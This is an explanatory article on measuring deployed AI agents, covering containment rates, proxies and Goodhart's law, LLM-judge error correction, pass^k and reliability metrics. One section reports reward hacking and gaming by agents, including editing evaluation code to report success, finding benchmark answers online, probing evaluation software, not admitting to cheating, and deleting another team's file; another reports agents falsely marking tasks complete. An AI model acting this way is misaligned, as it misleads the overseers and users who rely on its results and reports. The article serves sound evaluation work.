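# Evaluation metrics for deployed AI agents: task success, human intervention, user trust and failure diagnosis

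## Why clicks and usage do not show whether an agent works

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as issuing a refund, editing code, booking a flight or sending a message. Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent calls tools, which are functions that read from and write to other software. It usually calls several tools before it finishes. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

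Each run leaves a trace, which is a record of the messages, the model's stated reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. A trace can end with a report of success even when the task failed. In an example from Anthropic, an agent tells the customer in its last message that it has booked the flight, but the actual outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The customer sees the message but usually can't see the database, which is much of why agents are difficult to measure.

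A deployed agent is one that real users rely on, whether in full production or in a limited pilot. Before deployment, a team can test the agent on tasks with known answers. After deployment, the tasks come from users, nobody has written down the right answers, and the team relies mainly on its logs. The easiest metrics to get from logs are clicks and usage, which websites have tracked for decades.

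### What the web metrics measure

*Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010), by Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu of Google, lists the metrics that most web companies then tracked: page views, uptime, latency, earnings and seven-day active users (people who visited at least once in the past week). Session counts record visits. Publishers began to measure time spent, or dwell time, because a click doesn't show what happened after it. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) traces this argument through research on news and entertainment apps. Acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users take up, suits product recommendations and autocomplete, where the user sees the whole suggestion before keeping it.

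Clicks and usage make sense as metrics when the product is something to look at or buy. In 2012, for example, YouTube stopped maximising clicks and began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). YouTube wanted people to keep coming back, and watch time was closer to that goal than clicks were.

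Even on the web, clicks and usage are ambiguous. Rodden and colleagues warned that page views for a feature may rise because people like it or because a confusing interface has them clicking around for a way out. Search engineers distinguish "good" abandonment, where the user finds the answer on the results page without clicking, from "bad" abandonment, where the user gives up. *Using Interaction Data to Predict Engagement with Interactive Media* (2021) reviews attempts to tell the two apart, in which longer dwell times and more scrolling were associated with bad abandonment.

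The most striking case comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who got bad results searched again, and they clicked more on the advertisements, which had become relatively more useful. Bing's executives were tracking the company's progress by query share and revenue at the time. To explain the puzzle, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly query count into three factors:

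distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

The experiment's design fixes the first factor. The second should rise, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. The third should fall, provided that users still complete their tasks, because a good search engine needs fewer queries to answer a question. The total is a poor goal because it multiplies a factor that should rise by one that should fall, so the team made the second factor, sessions per user, a key part of its criterion instead. It would have preferred to count tasks but had no good way to identify them.

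### Heavy use and silent users

A high return rate does not show that an agent works, because users may come back to retry a request that failed. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) analysed 8,537 turns by 1,136 real users of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. The seven-day return rate was 79.1% after a failure and 60.4% after a success. Many of the returning users were trying again, as the next session repeated the earlier request in 38.6% of cases after a failure and 6.4% after a success. The median gap before the return was 9 minutes after a failure and 18.2 hours after a success.

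When Ren and Ahn excluded the repeats, the return rate was 47.5% after failure and 55.7% after success. The two intervals overlap, and Ren and Ahn concede that part of the reversal follows from the definition, which removes exactly the returns that failures cause. Their rules for detecting failed runs also caught only about a third of the failures that a language model found on closer reading. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much failures reduce loyalty, but much better evidence that raw return rates can make failure look better than success.

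Usage does carry some information about quality. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers a research assistant whose users gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of reports, so its developers used link clicks instead. Reports that an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's work) rated as high quality had a click rate of 5.5%, against 3.8% for low-quality ones, and a return rate of 62.3%, against 54.7%. The relation is weak. If half of all reports were good, learning that a user came back would raise the chance that their report was good from 50% to about 53%.

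A lack of complaints does not show that an agent worked, because users may not notice its mistakes. A person can usually see that a search result is bad, but an agent can act in places the user may never look. It can refund the wrong amount or reject a valid claim by citing a policy the customer has not read, and the customer may still thank it and leave. Acceptance rates have the same weakness, since users approve only the work they see.

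Some commercial measures count this silence as success. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its customer-service agent, Fin. Under the company's rules, set out in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution occurs when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. Intercom calls the second kind an assumed resolution, and charges for it even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed the conversation to a person. It cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation for more help. A post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), pointed out that a customer who emails or telephones three days later does not trigger this cancellation. Another customer's post, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*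 (2026), added that people sometimes confirm an answer and only later discover that it was wrong.

Ren and Ahn argue that outcomes are not missing at random, because the users who fail silently are the first to leave. Their method therefore labels single-turn sessions with no sign of trouble "censored" instead of counting them as successes.

### Proxies, construct validity and Goodhart's law

Clicks, return visits and assumed resolutions are proxies, which people measure because what they care about is harder to measure. Using a proxy is fine as long as someone has checked how well it tracks what they care about.

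Such a check tests construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it claims to capture. The idea comes from psychology, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Psychologists needed it because they were testing for things, such as personality, that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as impossible to verify directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several kinds of validity evidence for agents. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole of the thing, not only the part that is easy to count. Criterion validity means that it agrees with an outside standard, such as an expert's audit. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure doesn't change when something unrelated does. A support agent's count of closed cases would do badly on this last test if it rose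 whenever the company made its telephone number harder to find.

A formal benchmark does not necessarily show whether an agent works either. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of them used a contested definition of what they tested or did not define it.

A measure also becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Two quantities may move together for years, but once people have a reason to raise the first, they find ways to do it without raising the second. In customer service the usual target is the containment rate, the share of requests closed without a member of staff. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* calls it the most common metric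 in the trade and describes a call with a bot that could not solve the writer's problem and did not offer a transfer until the writer demanded one. The writer blames the operator's choice of metric. That is a guess about one call, but a containment target does give operators a reason to withhold transfers. Ren and Ahn turned the law into a test, rejecting any metric that improves when an earlier stage of the agent's work gets worse. They rejected the raw seven-day return rate for this reason.

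### An example: 1,000 refund requests

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent receives 1,000 refund requests. It closes 800 without help from staff and passes 150 to staff. In the other 50, the customer gives up. Auditors then check all 800 closed requests and find that the agent handled 640 correctly.

| What happened | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent closed it, correctly | 640 | 64% |
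| Agent closed it, wrongly | 160 | 16% |
| Agent passed it to staff | 150 | 15% |
| Customer gave up | 50 | 5% |

The containment rate is 800 / 1,000 = 80%. The rate of correct autonomous resolution is 640 / 1,000 = 64%. The 16 points between them are the 160 requests that the agent closed wrongly, and nothing in the usage logs need distinguish those from the rest. Some of the 160 customers may be delighted, since an agent that refunds too much gives nobody a reason to complain. (The share of closed requests that were correct, 640 / 800, also happens to be 80%. It answers a different question and has a different denominator.)

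Containment also depends on how a team counts customers who gave up. The contact-centre software from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how many contacts its AI agents hand to people. A manager who subtracted the 15% handoff rate from 100% would report containment of 85%, which counts the 50 abandoned requests as successes.

The second figure, 64%, depends on what counts as "correct". Contact centres have long had rubrics for this. According to the summary in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), auditors check that the ticket ended with the right decision, that any action on the account followed policy, and that nobody made a commitment without authority. Not all of the remaining 36% is failure. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents in production, treats an appropriate handoff to staff as a correct outcome. By that standard, each of the 150 requests that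 went to staff counts against the agent only if the agent should have handled it alone.

If the shop makes containment a target, the agent's developers might respond by hiding the option to speak to a person. Suppose 100 of the 150 handoffs then become closures, and the agent gets 20 of those right. Containment rises from 80% to 90%, but correct autonomous resolution rises only from 64% to 66%, and wrong closures increase from 160 to 240.

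Operators can report an agent's usage separately from its errors. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that a deployed support agent had an automation rate of 80.8% in its trial. Domain experts also read a sample of interactions and found at least one error in 9.3% of those the new agent handled, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Most of these errors may have been minor, since another assessment put critical errors at 0.7%. After launch, the weekly average automation rate was between 84.4% and 87.8%, but that rise alone does not show whether the error rate stayed the same. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) likewise reports self-service and return rates for five production agents alongside customer ratings (a separate measure with its own faults) and the failures that automatic evaluators found.

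### How teams evaluate agents in practice

Full audits are expensive, so most teams use less thorough checks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these practices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with agents in pilots, and they surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot.

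Of the deployed systems in the survey, 74% used human evaluation and 52% used LLM judges. Every question was optional, and these percentages come from only 31 respondents, of whom about 23 selected a human method and about 16 a model-based one. The paper's abstract says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the questionnaire asked respondents to select all the methods in the system that gave them confidence in its output, not the one they relied on most. The interviews partly support the abstract's claim. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge also had people checking, typically by sending experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

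Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. An A/B test compares two versions on randomly chosen groups of users, and its result is only as useful as the metric being compared. If the metric had been revenue, the version of Bing with the bug would have won.

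Teams also limited how many steps their agents could take before needing human input. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said the limit was ten steps or fewer, and 47% said four or fewer. Because these limits are set by design, they don't measure how often people actually step in.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, and they could interview only people whose companies allowed it. The interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 31, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence. The data are also a year old, and the step limits are probably the most out of date.

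The reasons teams gave for relying on people are likely to last longer. A compiler and tests can at least check a coding agent's work quickly, but most of the other agents in the interviews had no similarly quick check. One team learned of its insurance-approval agent's mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval.

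## Deciding whether a task succeeded

The 64% in the refund example came from auditors who checked every closed request and knew what a correct refund looked like. To produce a similar figure for its own agent, a team has to decide what outcome each task requires, which side effects it forbids, which tasks belong in the denominator, what evidence to collect, and how to grade that evidence. Any of these choices can change the result by many percentage points, even if the agent stays the same.

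### Required outcomes and forbidden side effects

For a refund, the required outcome might be that the payment system shows one refund to the customer who asked, for the amount the policy allows. The forbidden side effects might include refunding a second order, revealing another customer's address, or promising a discount without authority. The task succeeds only if the agent reaches the outcome and does none of these things.

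Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, put this into symbols. They work at Wajo, a company that makes a personal assistant called Fo, and they evaluated Fo on errands such as shopping and making bookings. For each run they recorded G, whether the agent achieved the goal, and, on tasks where a violation was possible, V, whether one occurred. A safe success is then

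S = G ∧ ¬V

or, in words, the goal without a violation. Before any run, they listed the violations that each task made possible and wrote rules for judging them. A spending limit, for example, covers the total charged, including fees, and applies to the whole task, so two purchases under the limit can break it together. A request to make a booking lets the agent contact the business, but it doesn't let the agent write to a friend whom the user might want to invite. Without such rules, graders would have to settle these cases after seeing what the agent did.

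Evaluators also need to count violations separately, because a single success rate treats all failures alike. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a coding agent gets the same score whether it fails because of a syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the code.

### The denominator

The task success rate is the number of tasks completed correctly divided by the number attempted, but teams can define "attempted" in several ways. The 64% in the refund example counts all 1,000 requests as attempts. If the shop's policy reserved 100 of the 150 handoffs for staff, the shop could fairly exclude those and report 640 / 900, or 71%. The 50 customers who gave up should still count, because they may have done so because of the agent.

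Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals and broken runs. Benchmarks often score a refusal as a failure. This is right for measuring how many customers got help, but Kirgis and colleagues list it among the ways a score can understate what a model can do. Olieslagers and colleagues left out runs that their graders could not settle, so Fo's completion rate is 220 of 309 runs instead of the planned 312. Three missing runs hardly matter, but a larger number would, particularly if difficult tasks were more likely to produce unclear results.

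The success rate also depends on whether the unit is a run or a task. Fo completed 71% of runs and 73% of tasks (76 of 104), counting a task as completed if most of its runs passed.

The rate of a forbidden side effect should be calculated only from runs in which it could have happened. Fo never overspent in the study's 172 runs of trap tasks, which tempt the agent to do something the user hasn't agreed to. But only nine of those runs involved a spending limit, and zero cases in nine runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 28% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Dividing by all 172 runs would have given an upper limit below 2%.

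### Sources of evidence

For an agent that works on databases or mailboxes, the most direct evidence of whether it succeeded is their state when the run ends. Olieslagers and colleagues read each simulated business's records to see what the agent had ordered, booked and paid, and read every message it had sent, including the list of recipients. This check catches an agent that reports a booking it never made. They also read the trace, because the payment looks the same whether or not the agent asked the user first.

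Developers can use automated tests to check an agent's code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real issues from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether each proposed change, or patch, works. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, compares these tests with human judgement. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the issue. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet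 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions may be different now.

Tests can also be too strict. Open-source developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues, so excessive strictness seems to be the much smaller problem on this benchmark.

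Expert review covers qualities that tests miss, but it is also an imperfect standard. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%.

LLM judges are cheaper than experts and can grade free text, which most automated tests can't. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop and had a judge grade the results against detailed, human-written rubrics. In one task, three models searched the catalogue for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as "VortexLabs", found nothing, and reported that the shop did not carry the graphics cards. Without a rubric, a judge that did not know the right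 answer would have had little reason to fail that reply. Verdicts may also become less stable if a model writes the rubric as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of evaluation methods, found this in LiveMCPBench, where chance affects both the rubric and the grading.

Sometimes the outcome that matters comes weeks later, when a bank reverses a refund or new code brings down a service. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, they merged considerably more code changes, but the number of incidents per change rose by 243%. A team that counted only merged changes would have missed the rise in incidents. Such comparisons can't show how much of the rise AI caused, since the teams may also have changed in other ways. Delayed outcomes are best used to check whether the faster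 measures were right.

The easiest evidence to collect is the agent's own report, and many agent frameworks rely on it to decide when a run should stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents end each message to a simulated telecom customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached, and compared the tags with the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag at least 90% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% after they finished, but only 6% to 12% in between. Most of the wrong tags in the middle of a task were for an earlier stage, but for the five models that were least accurate at that point, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete. In one run, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, and the agent declared the work done when the speed was 27.5 megabits per second.

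Newer models often make a different mistake, reporting a completed task as still at an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 reported the stage correctly 74% to 100% of the time during the task but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete, and all their mistakes after completion were of this kind. A success rate based on self-reports could therefore be too high for one model and too low for another, making it a poor way to compare them.

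### Errors in the answer key

Even a check that compares the final state with a written answer depends on the answer being right. Several wrong answers have been found in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and its successor τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a case in which a customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining flights cost $402 and $306. The agent made all the expected changes to the database and reported $708, but the benchmark marked the task as failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included the reservations the customer had just asked to cancel.

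Errors like this one are common enough to distort overall scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-bench's airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of leading agents' capability, measured by success on all five attempts at a task. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, repaired invalid tasks, and strong models then scored substantially higher on them. It also corrected a scoring fault that had favoured some models. With that correction, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, dropped from 93.3% to 28.7% on the airline tasks.

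Errors in the answer key matter more as the agent improves. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and each wrong answer causes a correct response to be marked as a failure, an agent that handles 98% of tasks correctly will score about 93%. Roughly seven in ten of its recorded failures will be due to errors in the key, so a team that tries to fix those failures will spend most of its time examining correct responses.

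Checking the answer key takes human work. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correction before use. A person also attempted some of the tasks the models had failed on every trial and completed them, showing that those tasks were at least possible.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct for that. Suppose the shop replaces its auditors with an LLM judge that passes 95% of correct refunds and 50% of wrong ones. Its verdicts on the 800 closed refunds would come out like this:

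| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 608 | 32 | 640 |
| Wrong refunds | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| All closed refunds | 688 | 112 | 800 |

The judge's verdicts give a success rate of 86% (688 of 800), but the true rate is 80%. The judge's figure is too high because it passed 80 wrong refunds and failed only 32 correct ones.

The correction uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct cases that it passes, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of wrong cases that it fails, here 0.50. The observed pass rate combines correct cases that pass and wrong cases that pass:

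observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and with the shop's numbers

(0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. This happens, for example, when a judge passes 95% of correct refunds and also 95% of wrong ones, because its verdicts then carry no information about which refunds were right.

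The corrected figure is less certain than the judge's 86%. For a proportion p measured on n cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). If the 800 refunds are a sample of the agent's work, the 86% has a margin of error of ±2.4 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.45, which widens the margin to ±5.3 points.

That still assumes the shop knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice it would estimate them from cases that people have audited. With 200 audited cases, of which 160 were correct and 40 wrong, the margin grows to about 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. If those 200 cases were a random sample of the same refunds, the auditors' count alone would give 80% with a margin of only 5.5 points, so the shop would get a better estimate for this batch by ignoring the judge.

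The judge becomes useful in later months, when the shop can apply the same error rates to new refunds without another full audit. This works only while the agent's mistakes stay similar. A new version might make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. The judge would be more likely to pass the subtle ones, so the old correction would overstate the new version's success rate.

### Cost per successful task

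A price per closed request has the same weakness as the containment rate. At Intercom's price of $0.99, the shop's 800 closures cost $792, or $1.24 for each of the 640 correct refunds. If correcting each of the 160 wrong refunds costs another $10 (an invented figure), the total rises to $2,392, or $3.74 per correct refund.

If the shop hid the option to speak to a person and ended up with 660 correct closures and 240 wrong ones, the price per closure would still be $0.99, but the cost per correct refund, including repairs, would rise to $4.99. A full account would add the cost of checking the agent's work, which can be high when only an expert can grade the task.

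### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent can also pass a valid check in a way the check's designers did not intend. A support agent graded on whether a ticket is closed can close it without solving the customer's problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples in which agents copied a fix from later versions of the code in the project's history, found a benchmark's answers online, or edited the evaluation code to report success.

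The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target or probing the evaluation software. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates from the institute's charts, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These are rates of attempted cheating, and many of the attempts may have failed. They are also lower bounds, because the LLM monitor used to detect attempts misses some.

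Asking the model is a poor way to detect cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the remaining rates, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

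With only 25 scenarios, small differences between rates could be chance, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a company can't assume its own agent will cheat as often. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

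The wording of a task may encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Cheating then spread through the shared record of submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. The confidence intervals above assume that errors in one run are independent of errors in the next, so they are less reliable for agents that share their work.

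Teams can make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them. They should also read a random sample of the traces that passed, because people usually investigate failures and a successful cheat is recorded as a pass. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

### Scoring completion and violations on the same runs

A team that measures only violations will favour agents that avoid acting, because an agent can't send a wrong message if it sends none. The Wajo study therefore pairs each trap with a control, a nearly identical task in which the agent should act. In one kind of trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email without having approved it. The agent should ask before sending, and the simulated user then says no. In the control, the user says yes and the agent has to send the email, so an agent that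 never acted would fail.

Olieslagers and colleagues ran every task three times on each system, in a simulated world of businesses and people. Three of the systems were models given the same tools as Fo and a one-sentence instruction. The researchers also tested Fo without its guardrails (checks that can hold or edit a message before Fo sends it) and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed |
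|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instruction | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instruction | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instruction | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |

The study's "trust rate", in the middle column, measures the agent's behaviour, not anyone's attitude. Fo has a large lead there, and the last column shows that this did not come from refusing everything, although Fo passed slightly fewer controls than the basic models. By the stricter measure S, Fo reached the goal without a violation in 85% of runs on the trust tasks, but in only 61% of the errands that contained a hazard such as a price above the user's limit.

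The guardrails may matter less than they appear to in the table. They added 6 points to the middle column, but the interval, from −0.6 to 13.9, includes zero. OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, which partly explains its result.

The main reservation is that Wajo tested its own product on tasks its staff had designed. The staff also read every violation the graders flagged and rated its seriousness. They judged none of Fo's ten violations to be a clear harm, compared with 15 to 34 for each of the basic models. Outsiders might have rated them differently. The simulated user, itself a language model, made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and the team excluded 32 runs in which this changed a grade. Wajo has not yet measured how often its LLM judges agree with human raters, so nobody can apply the correction for judge error to these results. It plans to release the simulated world, the tasks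 and the graders, which would let others run the comparison.

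## Whether the agent succeeds repeatedly and predictably

A task success rate is an average, so it doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks several times each. Agent A always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. Both average 80%. A team could give A the eight kinds of task it can do and keep the other two for staff. The team couldn't divide the work this way with B, and B might give different answers to two customers with identical refund claims.

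### Success on every attempt

The most common measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. It comes from τ-bench, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). If p is the agent's probability of success on a given task, then

pass^k = the mean of p^k over all tasks

For four attempts, A gets (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.80 and B gets 0.8^4 = 0.41.

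An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A's pass@4 is still 0.80, but B's is 1 − 0.2^4, or more than 0.99, which puts B well ahead of A even though it is far behind on the newer measure.

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a developer with dependable tests can. A shop can't issue a refund four times and keep the correct one, so it needs pass^k. The choice can reverse a ranking. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven models five times each on 100 difficult coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra.

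The average success rate alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 incident-repair tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been 0.59^5, or 7%. The actual figure was 33%, because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

A team therefore has to repeat each task. Production logs rarely help, since a customer usually makes a request once, so the team needs a test copy of the system that it can reset between attempts. From n runs of a task with c successes, the standard estimate is

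pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of those choices that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs can't support that reading. An agent whose true rate was 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average, but for a single task it is very noisy when k is close to n.

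Rerunning a whole benchmark and comparing the totals doesn't show how consistent an agent is on each task, because changes on individual tasks cancel out. In the coding tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 varied more than any other model between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 17 points out of 100. Yet its overall score had the smallest run-to-run margin, ±0.4 points. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that average scores hardly moved when agents repeated the tasks, but of the 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time.

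### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can have a low pass^k because it always fails certain tasks or because it fails unpredictably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reliability from ability. They drew on safety standards in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other fields, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

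Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. The main metric, outcome consistency, is

C_out = the mean of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks

where p is now the observed share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1.0 and agent B scores 0.6^2 = 0.36. With only five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average, because short series of runs agree by chance more often than long ones.

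Outcome consistency needs to appear beside the success rate, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.0. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another solved 50.3% and scored 0.55. A team can at least plan for consistent failure. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one category of task, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so a team could assign that category to people.

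The preprint of the Princeton study miscalculated this metric. Its variance formula overstated the spread of pass/fail results, so any task with mixed results scored zero. A task with four successes in five attempts should have scored 0.36. Princeton University has since corrected the figures, so the preprint's scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

Two further metrics measure whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in similar proportions across runs, and whether it takes them in the same order. Another metric, resource consistency, is lower when cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

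Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change. Each metric divides accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1:

R = min(changed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently, prompt robustness is 0.90. Fault robustness covers errors such as timeouts, and environment robustness covers changes such as a new date format in a database.

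Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will succeed. It has three metrics. Calibration compares confidence with results. The evaluator sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence, and then

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in the bin and N is the total. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both:

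P_brier = 1 − the mean of (confidence − outcome)^2

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", which makes lower scores better.)

Two agents that each solve eight tasks out of ten can differ on all three:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on the eight successes, 30% on the two failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

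The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a team decide which work to check. Although the second agent's percentages are slightly off, a team could accept all work with confidence above 50% and send the rest to staff.

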